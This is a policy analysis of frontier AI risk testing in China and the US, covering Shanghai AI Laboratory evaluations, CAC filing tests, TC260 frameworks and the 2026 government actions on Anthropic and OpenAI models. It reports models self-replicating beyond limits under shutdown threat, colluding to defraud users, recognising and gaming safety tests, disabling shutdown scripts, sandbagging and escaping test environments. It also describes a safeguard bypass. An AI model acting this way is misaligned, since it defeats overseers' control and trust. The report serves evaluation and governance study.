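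The researchers then added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed. o4-mini made copies in three trials, up from two without the threat, and the researchers suggest that pressure to survive made it more likely to break the rule. One extra trial is very weak evidence for that, though o4-mini also made more copies than it needed in two trials, which it had not done before the threat.

**Collusion.** On a simulated social network, malicious agents could send one another private messages and work together to defraud other users. The researchers did not assign zones because this danger depends on the whole system as well as any one model's ability. They report that newer models tended to score worse on safety for collusion, as they did for hacking and persuasion.

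### The February 2026 update

The newest known version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is 1.5, dated 15 February 2026. It covers 13 newer models. Eight are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. The American ones include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

The update has new experiments on hacking, persuasion, deception, AI research and self-replication, but none on biology, chemistry or collusion. The laboratory's latest biology and chemistry scores in this series therefore come from models available by 10 July 2025.

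Some of the new work is about how models become dishonest or unsafe during training or use. The researchers found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its training data consisted of flawed examples. Agents that built up their own memories and tools sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts, and reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection. But agents that used Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

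Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. One training method cut the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%. In another experiment, an attacking agent looked for flaws in a system, and a defending agent used the attacker's reports to repair them.

The hacking test grew from 15 simulated attacks to 32. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 28%. These scores can't be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 41.7% in 2025 to measure progress, because the researchers had added tasks and changed the weighting. They had chosen the 50% yellow line for the old test, so it does not carry over either.

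The report is also inconsistent about whether any model got past any of the three well-configured firewalls in the test. According to the text, none did. But in the table of scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each got past one, and their overall scores include the points for it. Without those points, GPT-5.2 would have scored about 21%. The inconsistency matters because getting past an up-to-date defence is one of the most realistic parts of the test.

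Grok 4's result is also odd, because it exploited only one of 17 single flaws while a much smaller ByteDance model exploited five. Refusals or a problem with the test software could explain this better than a lack of ability, but Liu and colleagues do not discuss it. They call the ByteDance model the weakest, although their table puts Grok 4 last.

### Hacking tests in Shanghai and at the US centre

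Both the laboratory and the US centre have tested models on Cybench, so their results can be roughly compared. The laboratory's highest score in July 2025 was 25%, for R1, well below the yellow line of 40%. The centre's September scores for newer models were 40% for DeepSeek V3.1, which is at that line, and 73.5% for GPT-5, which is far above it.

Part of the difference comes from newer models, and part may come from weak elicitation in Shanghai. The laboratory ran each puzzle once, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer. A model that needed longer to find the flaw failed, even if an attacker could have let it continue.

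By 2026 the laboratory allowed five attempts at each simulated attack and up to 150 steps on the harder ones. Its tasks still mostly involved known flaws in web software, while the US centre's ExploitBench tests used recent flaws in Chrome. The US centre also switched off American models' outer filters. The laboratory tested closed models through ordinary commercial interfaces in 2025 and describes no special access in 2026, so a low score for an American model may partly reflect its safeguards.

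The laboratory's tests are more realistic in that they place non-vulnerable machines among the vulnerable ones and put some targets behind firewalls. Models that could exploit a flaw in isolation often wasted effort on machines that did not have it. By contrast, the simulated company network that the American and British institutes used for Kimi K3 had no active defenders.

Liu and colleagues concluded in February that no model they tested could complete an attack across several linked networks. In July, Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in the American and British institutes' test in one of ten attempts. The tests differed, but a government relying on the February report alone would have had outdated information about what models could do within five months.

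The laboratory may also have had too little computing power in 2025. It ran most open-weight models on eight Nvidia A100 chips, but used outside interfaces for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama. Chen and colleagues say they did not run DeepSeek's models themselves in the replication tests because their computing power was limited. They therefore had less control over the test than the US centre had when it ran its own copies.

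### Are the thresholds justified?

Chen and colleagues based the two yellow lines they proposed for hacking, at 40% of the puzzles and 50% of the attack points, largely on the scores in the same report. They did not explain why a model that solves 40% of puzzles is more worrying than one that solves 30%. The lines for persuasion, deception and self-replication have the same weakness. A tester who sets a line after seeing the scores can influence how many models cross it, even without meaning to.

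The biology lines are better founded because they start from human expert performance. But the baseline for the largest set of questions on hazardous knowledge comes from only two experts, who worked without outside resources. The researchers provisionally set the expert level for the toxicity questions at 80%. They call the yellow lines preliminary and recommend detailed threat modelling before anyone relies on them.

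The red lines are even harder to apply. In the summary, the researchers state that no model crossed one, but in the chapters on hacking, persuasion, deception, AI research and self-replication, they explain that their tests cannot properly assess the red line. For these areas, the statement means only that they found no evidence of a crossing, using tests that were unlikely to detect one. The researchers are also more cautious about the yellow line for hacking in that chapter than in the summary, and do not rule out that the strongest models had crossed it.

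Despite these problems, developers can still use a yellow result to decide where to look more closely, as the researchers recommend. A green result is much weaker evidence, especially for deciding to release a model without further tests.

### Can public questions stand in for weapons work?

All 18 models beat the expert baseline on the questions about biological weapons. Even Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the smallest, got 73.5% right, compared with 60.5% for the experts. A test that every model passes cannot identify the few that might really help someone build a weapon. The questions are also public, so models may have seen them in training.

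Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They point out that a real attacker does not choose from a list of answers, and cite earlier studies in which models that scored 60–75% gave people no significant advantage over using the internet. The researchers had no access to more sensitive private tests, such as one on practical virology.

Some models outperformed experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions in the Shanghai tests. Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices used other models from the same period and found no clear gain in the novices' completion rate. The trial was small, but it suggests that testing models on written instructions is a poor substitute for observing people work in a laboratory.

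Other features of the Shanghai tests may have made the models look less capable than they were. The researchers describe their elicitation in biology as low, and they ran some tests without the search tools and databases that the test designers intended models to use. They suggest that with better elicitation, the strongest models might already have crossed the yellow line for laboratory troubleshooting. In the tests as run, even o4-mini was about four points on the safe side of that line.

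Easy, public questions can exaggerate the danger, while poor elicitation can hide it. These results don't show which error is larger, which is a good reason to run an uplift study. The laboratory can evidently organise research with thousands of people, since it did so for persuasion, but online conversations are much cheaper and safer than laboratory work and may also be easier to fit into a broad survey of risks.

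### The laboratory's own models

Neither report includes any of the laboratory's own models. This avoids the conflict of interest between its roles as developer and evaluator, but it leaves outsiders with no risk scores for the models the laboratory could test most thoroughly. The laboratory could publish these scores and let another institution repeat the tests.

The reports are otherwise fairly open. They name the models, list scores for individual tests and include many of the instructions given to the agents. Much of the 2025 work used Inspect, the free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so other researchers can repeat it. AI Frontiers called the 2025 report a significant step forward for China and said the risks it covered and the methods it used were closer to those in American and British work, but judged the field in China much less mature.

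Unlike the US centre, the laboratory has also published tests of biological and chemical knowledge in named American models. The results are old and the tests have serious flaws, but outsiders can examine those flaws because the scores and methods are public.

### Concordia AI and Neo Research

Groups outside the Chinese state have continued work that the laboratory's reports leave unfinished. The 2025 framework's advice to control or suspend a release is little help once an open-weight model is public. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published a risk framework for such models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

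Three Z.ai employees helped write the framework. This matters because Z.ai makes GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, and may be more willing to use a framework its own staff worked on than one written by outsiders. But the framework is only a plan, and published test results would be better evidence that Z.ai follows it.

Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, has examined whether Chinese models recognise that they are being tested. Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai using a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. Chow (2026) reported the findings in June in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

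Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80% on this measure. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional. Neo warned that if models behave better when they recognise a test, developers' results may not reflect how the models behave after release.

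A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. To find out whether it does, testers would need to compare its behaviour in situations it recognises as tests with its behaviour in similar situations it takes to be real. But the finding is a particular problem for Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 experiment on uncontrolled AI research, in which the researchers simply told models whether anyone was watching. A model that recognised the experiment as a test could behave well in both conditions and get a perfect safety score.

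## What do CAICT and China's official tests measure?

China's compulsory test for public AI services mainly measures whether a model's answers are politically and socially acceptable. The standard it is based on lists 31 risks, but not help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. Chinese officials have described those dangers in print since 2024, most recently in a framework published in September 2026, but the framework is voluntary.

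### Who has to file

The duty to file comes from China's July 2023 rules on generative AI. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means chatbots, image generators and similar products open to the public. If a company builds its product on a model that someone else has already filed, it only has to register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

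By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice on recent filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filings at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. The CAC therefore accepted almost 500 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

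Whether a model requires a filing depends on who uses it, not on how capable it is. A developer must file even a weak chatbot if it is for the general public, but does not have to file a much stronger model that only its own staff use.

### From self-test to filing number

The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The lawyers contradicted one another on some details and said that practice kept changing. The main steps were these:

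1. The company makes an older and easier "algorithm filing", which is largely a formality. The law firm Fangda Partners describes the same double duty in *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).
2. The company tests its model against the official standard. It may hire an outside tester, but almost none do.
3. It sends the authorities its self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
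4. It opens test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they try again.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the service gets a number that it has to display to users.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial source, estimates that filing takes three to six months and registration takes two to three months. Repeated rounds of testing could explain much of the variation.

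Outsiders know least about the officials' own tests in step 4. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had passed this work to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which agencies. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the paperwork to Beijing. The CAC had not published what these tests cover, so officials could be asking models about weapons without outsiders knowing, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to take priority.

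### The question banks

The companies' own tests are much better documented. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document called TC260-003 in February 2024 (TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)). A national standard with almost the same name followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and describes three tests of a model's answers:

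| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions cover China's political system, history and heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health. The company has to update all the questions at least once a month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly.

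A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy information". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of the filtered data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to complete the compulsory filing. Provincial offices often demand more than the minimum, according to NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services. NetEase advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%, Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

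Bit Wise, who analysed a 2024 draft, points out that the tests require no red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The final version keeps the same question-and-answer tests but adds some security work, such as checking the model for backdoors and monitoring users' inputs for attacks. This work protects the model from outsiders but doesn't measure what they could do with its help.

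### How much of the test concerns catastrophe?

The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each of the 31 risks, so it is possible to work out how much weight each category gets:

| Category | Risks | Questions per risk | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 |
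| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

Political and social content (the top two rows) accounts for 850 of the 1,130 required questions, or 75%. The list of questions a model should refuse has to cover only these two categories. Developers can decide how to use the other 870 questions in a bank of 2,000.

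Developers don't have to include any questions about catastrophic capabilities. The "socialist core values" category includes promoting terrorism and endangering national security, and another category includes endangering someone's health. A careful developer could put questions about pathogens or malware under those headings.

Even then, the scoring would hide a dangerous result. Suppose a developer's bank of 2,000 questions includes 20 about weapons, and the model gives dangerous answers to all of them. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these questions, so the model could still score 99% on a test with a pass mark of 90%. An average is a reasonable way to measure how often a chatbot gives offensive answers, because no single answer matters much, but an attacker might need only a few useful answers about weapons.

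An earlier official document, TC260-003, told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons. It did not explain how to test for these risks. Bit Wise found that the draft national standard left the passage out, and the final list of risks does not include it either.

TC260 published a separate framework on catastrophic risks four months after the draft, so removing the clause doesn't show that it stopped caring about them. A standard needs requirements that an inspector can check, and the clause had none. But its removal left companies with no reason to develop tests for catastrophic risks for their filings.

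### CAICT and the industry ministry's new benchmark

The industry ministry's institutes run their own tests. Outsiders can use CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, whose July 2025 results covered 15 models, to compare developers. They cannot use the filing system this way because the CAC announces only successful filings.

CAICT's benchmark is different from the CAC's filing test. About 40 organisations drafted the national standard, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but not CAICT. CAICT may influence frontier testing more through standards than through its own tests. In the conference reports by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo groups CAICT with TC260 as a standards body.

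On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under the ministry, invited companies and experts to help build a new safety benchmark. It argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform to support compliance. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

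The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, as does the national standard, which the centre helped to draft. The two lists are therefore probably the same or very similar. If so, the new benchmark will not require questions about weapons, hacking or loss of control either.

Its methods will be more demanding, however. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. It also wants to curb jailbreaks. Engineers who can do this for political content could use many of the same techniques to test a model's refusals about pathogens, but they would still need someone else to judge whether its answers were correct. The notice only invited partners, and Chen reports no obligation on developers to submit their models.

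### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260 has published a broader AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also described systems that might gather resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans.

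Version 1.0 proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold. The registration requirement would have resembled the American category of covered frontier models, but with a threshold for general ability and not just hacking. Two years later, the filing system still selects services by their audience.

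The 2025 version added practical measures such as emergency shutdown. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and calls for work on shared international norms for catastrophic risks. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control.

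TC260 also warns that some model behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. It describes models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers or hide what they can do. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. None of the filing system's three tests could detect such behaviour, because they only grade answers to questions.

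The framework also warns that attackers could launch complex hacking operations with ordinary written instructions, and that an AI agent might attack a system on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. It notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers cannot repair every copy.

TC260 wants to grade a system's risk by where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a three-layer testing system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. CNR carried his interview with state television in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

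In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed routine professional testing of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. The CAC had already accepted well over 1,000 filings by then, so Wang's statement suggests that the current checks are weak even at measuring whether safeguards work, which is easier than measuring dangerous capabilities.

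The framework is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Until the CAC writes parts of it into the filing requirements, a company can complete its filing without testing for most of the dangers the framework describes.

### Could content testers take on catastrophic risks?

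Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that if the filing system worked as a licensing system, it could become "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks". After the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Graylin concluded that regulators focused on information were unlikely to accept proposals about loss of control, but might accept joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Triolo, at the same conference, thought official thinking was beginning to change. Version 3.0 of the official framework, published two months later, supports Triolo's view, but the compulsory test has not changed.

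The filing system already gives officials several things that a frontier tester needs. They can use a product before the public does, and companies must cooperate to complete the filing, whereas the US centre has to negotiate access. The 2023 rules require a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", which is broad enough for a revised standard to add tests for weapons and hacking risks without a new law.

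Companies are also used to writing questions, updating them every month, grading the answers and repeating the assessment after important changes to a model. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories follow government rules even though they consider the existing ones burdensome. Companies would probably write 50 questions about pathogens if the CAC asked for them.

The regulators also have experience working on a large scale. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The filing system has also expanded to new kinds of products, such as AI that runs on phones.

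But much of this experience would not carry over. Content graders cannot tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, and China's civilian testers seem to have few links with specialists who can.

Letting companies supply their own questions would also be a problem for biological weapons, though it is cheap and fairly harmless for political content. Hundreds of companies would each have to collect hazardous questions and model answers and send them to regulators. Companies without biologists would write poor questions, and any good set would be dangerous if it leaked. A central body would have to write the questions and keep them secret, as the US government does with its classified cyber tests.

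The present system is even less suited to agent tests. Officials can work through a list of questions using an ordinary test account, but a simulated network attack takes far more preparation and ideally uses a version without safeguards. The test accounts that lawyers described give access to a launch-ready product, presumably with its filters on.

Testing only the strongest models would take far fewer people than testing every filed service. The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October 2026. Giving each 14 person-weeks of testing, the rough figure estimated above for the US centre, would have occupied more than 200 people for those two months. But most of the services are far from the frontier. If the CAC chose the 20 strongest models each year, the same amount of testing per model would take 280 person-weeks, or about six full-time specialists. A serious programme would need more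 than that, particularly for uplift studies, but it would still be tiny compared with the content-testing system.

The size of China's content-testing system is a poor guide to how easily China could test for catastrophic capabilities. China could soon check whether models refuse dangerous requests, since that needs only new questions and some expert graders. Measuring what the models can do would require a small specialist team, a rule for choosing which models to test, and access to versions without safeguards.

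The three-layer system Li described could combine the two. The CAC could require the developers of the strongest models to submit them for outside verification, and Shanghai AI Laboratory or another technical body could run the tests. Because the laboratory competes with those developers, the CAC might have to choose another tester or compel them to hand over their models.

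## Can a test result stop or change a release?

In June 2026, fears about hacking led the Trump administration to force two Anthropic models off the market and persuade OpenAI to delay the general launch of GPT-5.6. The US centre, then called CAISI, made neither decision, and its tests seem to have had little effect on the one about Anthropic. In China, the CAC can hold back any public AI service until it accepts the company's filing. No US tester has that power, but the CAC's best-documented uses of it concern content.

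### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, with help from the US government, UK AISI and private groups. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says the government knew the release date and did not object.

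Relations between the US government and Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

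Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

On 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could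 not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later wrote that Fable had identified some software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

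Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison was the right one, because a bypass adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The comparison does not rule out that a better bypass could have unlocked the model's full hacking ability, which was presumably what worried officials.

### What brought them back

On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

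Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, set three conditions: Anthropic had to look for security risks and fix them, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

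A test result had therefore changed a released model, but the test was Amazon's. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and to have had little influence on what followed. Anthropic says the centre thought highly of both the old and the new safeguards. If so, the government withdrew a model over safeguards that its own civilian testers rated highly, although Anthropic does not say when they tested the old ones. The centre's opinion may have helped to end the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is not a technical standard.

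### An export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never one this broad. The restriction applied inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's country.

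It is doubtful whether answering a customer's prompt transfers any technology, since the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. On 15 June, before the letter was public, the law professor Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

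Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick had cited a rule on military-intelligence users from countries including China and Russia, but he restricted nearly all foreigners. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

This power does not depend on any test. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the government did not have to publish evidence. The power also works only if a model has foreign users, so it would not cover a dangerous model that only American staff used inside a company.

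### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI received a request, not an order, to limit its next model release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to the White House offices headed by Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, citing an unnamed source. It also reports that Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

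OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed on 26 June that the company was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Bloomberg counted 20 of them, according to The Stack. OpenAI objected to making this the normal process, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. The general launch followed on 9 July.

A White House official said that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. This accurately describes Executive Order 14409. But two weeks before its request to OpenAI, the government had shown in the Anthropic case that it could act against a company that refused. One person familiar with that case called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

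The centre seems to have mattered more this time. An unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the centre did the additional testing before the general launch, while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

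This is the best public evidence that government testing changed an American release, but it is weak. Altman's remark does not link any particular change to a test result, and he had good reason to flatter officials whose goodwill he needed. Transformer considers the centre peripheral in this case too. Both accounts could be right if the centre ran the tests and others made the decision.

The source who described the request said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI, however, placed the model below the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. The public does not know whether the government's test results contradicted OpenAI's or whether officials just wanted more time.

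| Question | On the record | Reported without a named source |
|---|---|---|
| What led to the controls on Anthropic? | Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards | Jassy told Bessent; at least five other companies also called officials |
| Who decided? | Lutnick signed the letters | Bessent, Sacks and others had more influence than Lutnick |
| What did the centre test? | Anthropic says it tested the old and new safeguards | It tested the model days before the shutdown |
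| Who delayed GPT-5.6? | OpenAI says the government asked | Two White House offices made the request |
| What did the centre test? | Altman praised the government's technical ability but did not name the centre | The centre ran the tests before general release |

Both cases were about hacking, so we can't tell from them whether the administration would act if a test showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen or tended to escape its operator's control.

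### What the CAC can hold back

According to Bit Wise, companies adjust a new service during filing until officials are satisfied, so official tests routinely delay and change Chinese models. The CAC does not need a broad reading of an export law or a company's goodwill to get these changes. The known tests mainly cover political and social content.

Outsiders might never find out if the CAC held back a model because of a catastrophic capability, since the agency publishes only successful filings. A company that had to remove dangerous knowledge from its model would be listed like any other, and a company that gave up would not be listed.

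Enforcement after launch is more visible, but much of the public record consists of totals. The CAC's figures for its 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, for example, do not show whether any of the offending products could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Content counts measure what people published, and a model could be highly dangerous without adding to them.

The CAC could probably find grounds to refuse a filing over a dangerous capability, since the official standard lists endangering national security as a risk. But it would first have to learn of the danger. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT have no known duty to report such a finding to the CAC, and the compulsory tests are unlikely to reveal it. The filing power also would not cover a model that a company used only internally.

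### Why open weights escape correction

Anthropic could shut Fable down in less than five hours because every request passed through computers it controlled. It could also improve the model's safeguards by adding a classifier, then put it back on sale. Neither remedy works on published weights, because people who have copies can keep using and sharing them even if the developer deletes or replaces the originals.

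American export law exempts software that is already widely available. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that open-weight models have avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This objection is fair for open weights but too sweeping for a model like Fable, because the company's servers are such a chokepoint.

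China can order companies on its territory to stop offering an open-weight model or a service built on it. It cannot recall copies in other countries, and policing private copies at home would be hard. The filing system may also miss open-weight releases, because it applies to public services and a developer that only uploads a file is arguably not providing one.

A test can affect an open-weight release only before the weights are published. The American and British report on Kimi K3 came out before then, but neither institute had any power over Moonshot, and the voluntary US framework does not cover open-weight models. The reported Chinese plan to restrict the most capable models could let test results affect a release, if the government adopts it and tests the models before publication.

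### Proposals to join testing to authority

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over a model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The US centre, under a statute | None new | House Science Committee considered it in late June |
| Great American AI Act | Private auditors licensed by the centre | None; developers could ignore the auditors' advice | Discussion draft, not introduced by mid-2026 |
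| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators without a licence | The government could block a model by proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Leaked on 16 October; Anthropic is revising part of it |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers, including some inside companies | The government could block risky training | Published on 30 November |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but it would not oblige anyone to act on a test result. It would also require a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST.

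The draft Great American AI Act would go further. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing the private auditors that every frontier developer would need. A developer could still release a model after an auditor found a serious danger in it. According to Transformer, a clause overriding state AI laws lost the draft most Democrats' support and left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

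Anthropic's bill became public when Politico obtained a confidential draft. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

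The advocates have a point, because a laboratory test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can rarely show that someone is about to use it to cause a disaster. To prove an imminent risk, the government might need intelligence about a particular attacker, which the centre does not collect. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is accurate, the government could not have met this standard in June.

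Amodei has called for broader powers. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed letting the government block the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extends the idea to training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would cover models that a company uses internally for months before release, which the 30-day American window and the Chinese filing system do not cover.

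Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks on the day the essay appeared, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's competitors did not have to delay their models.

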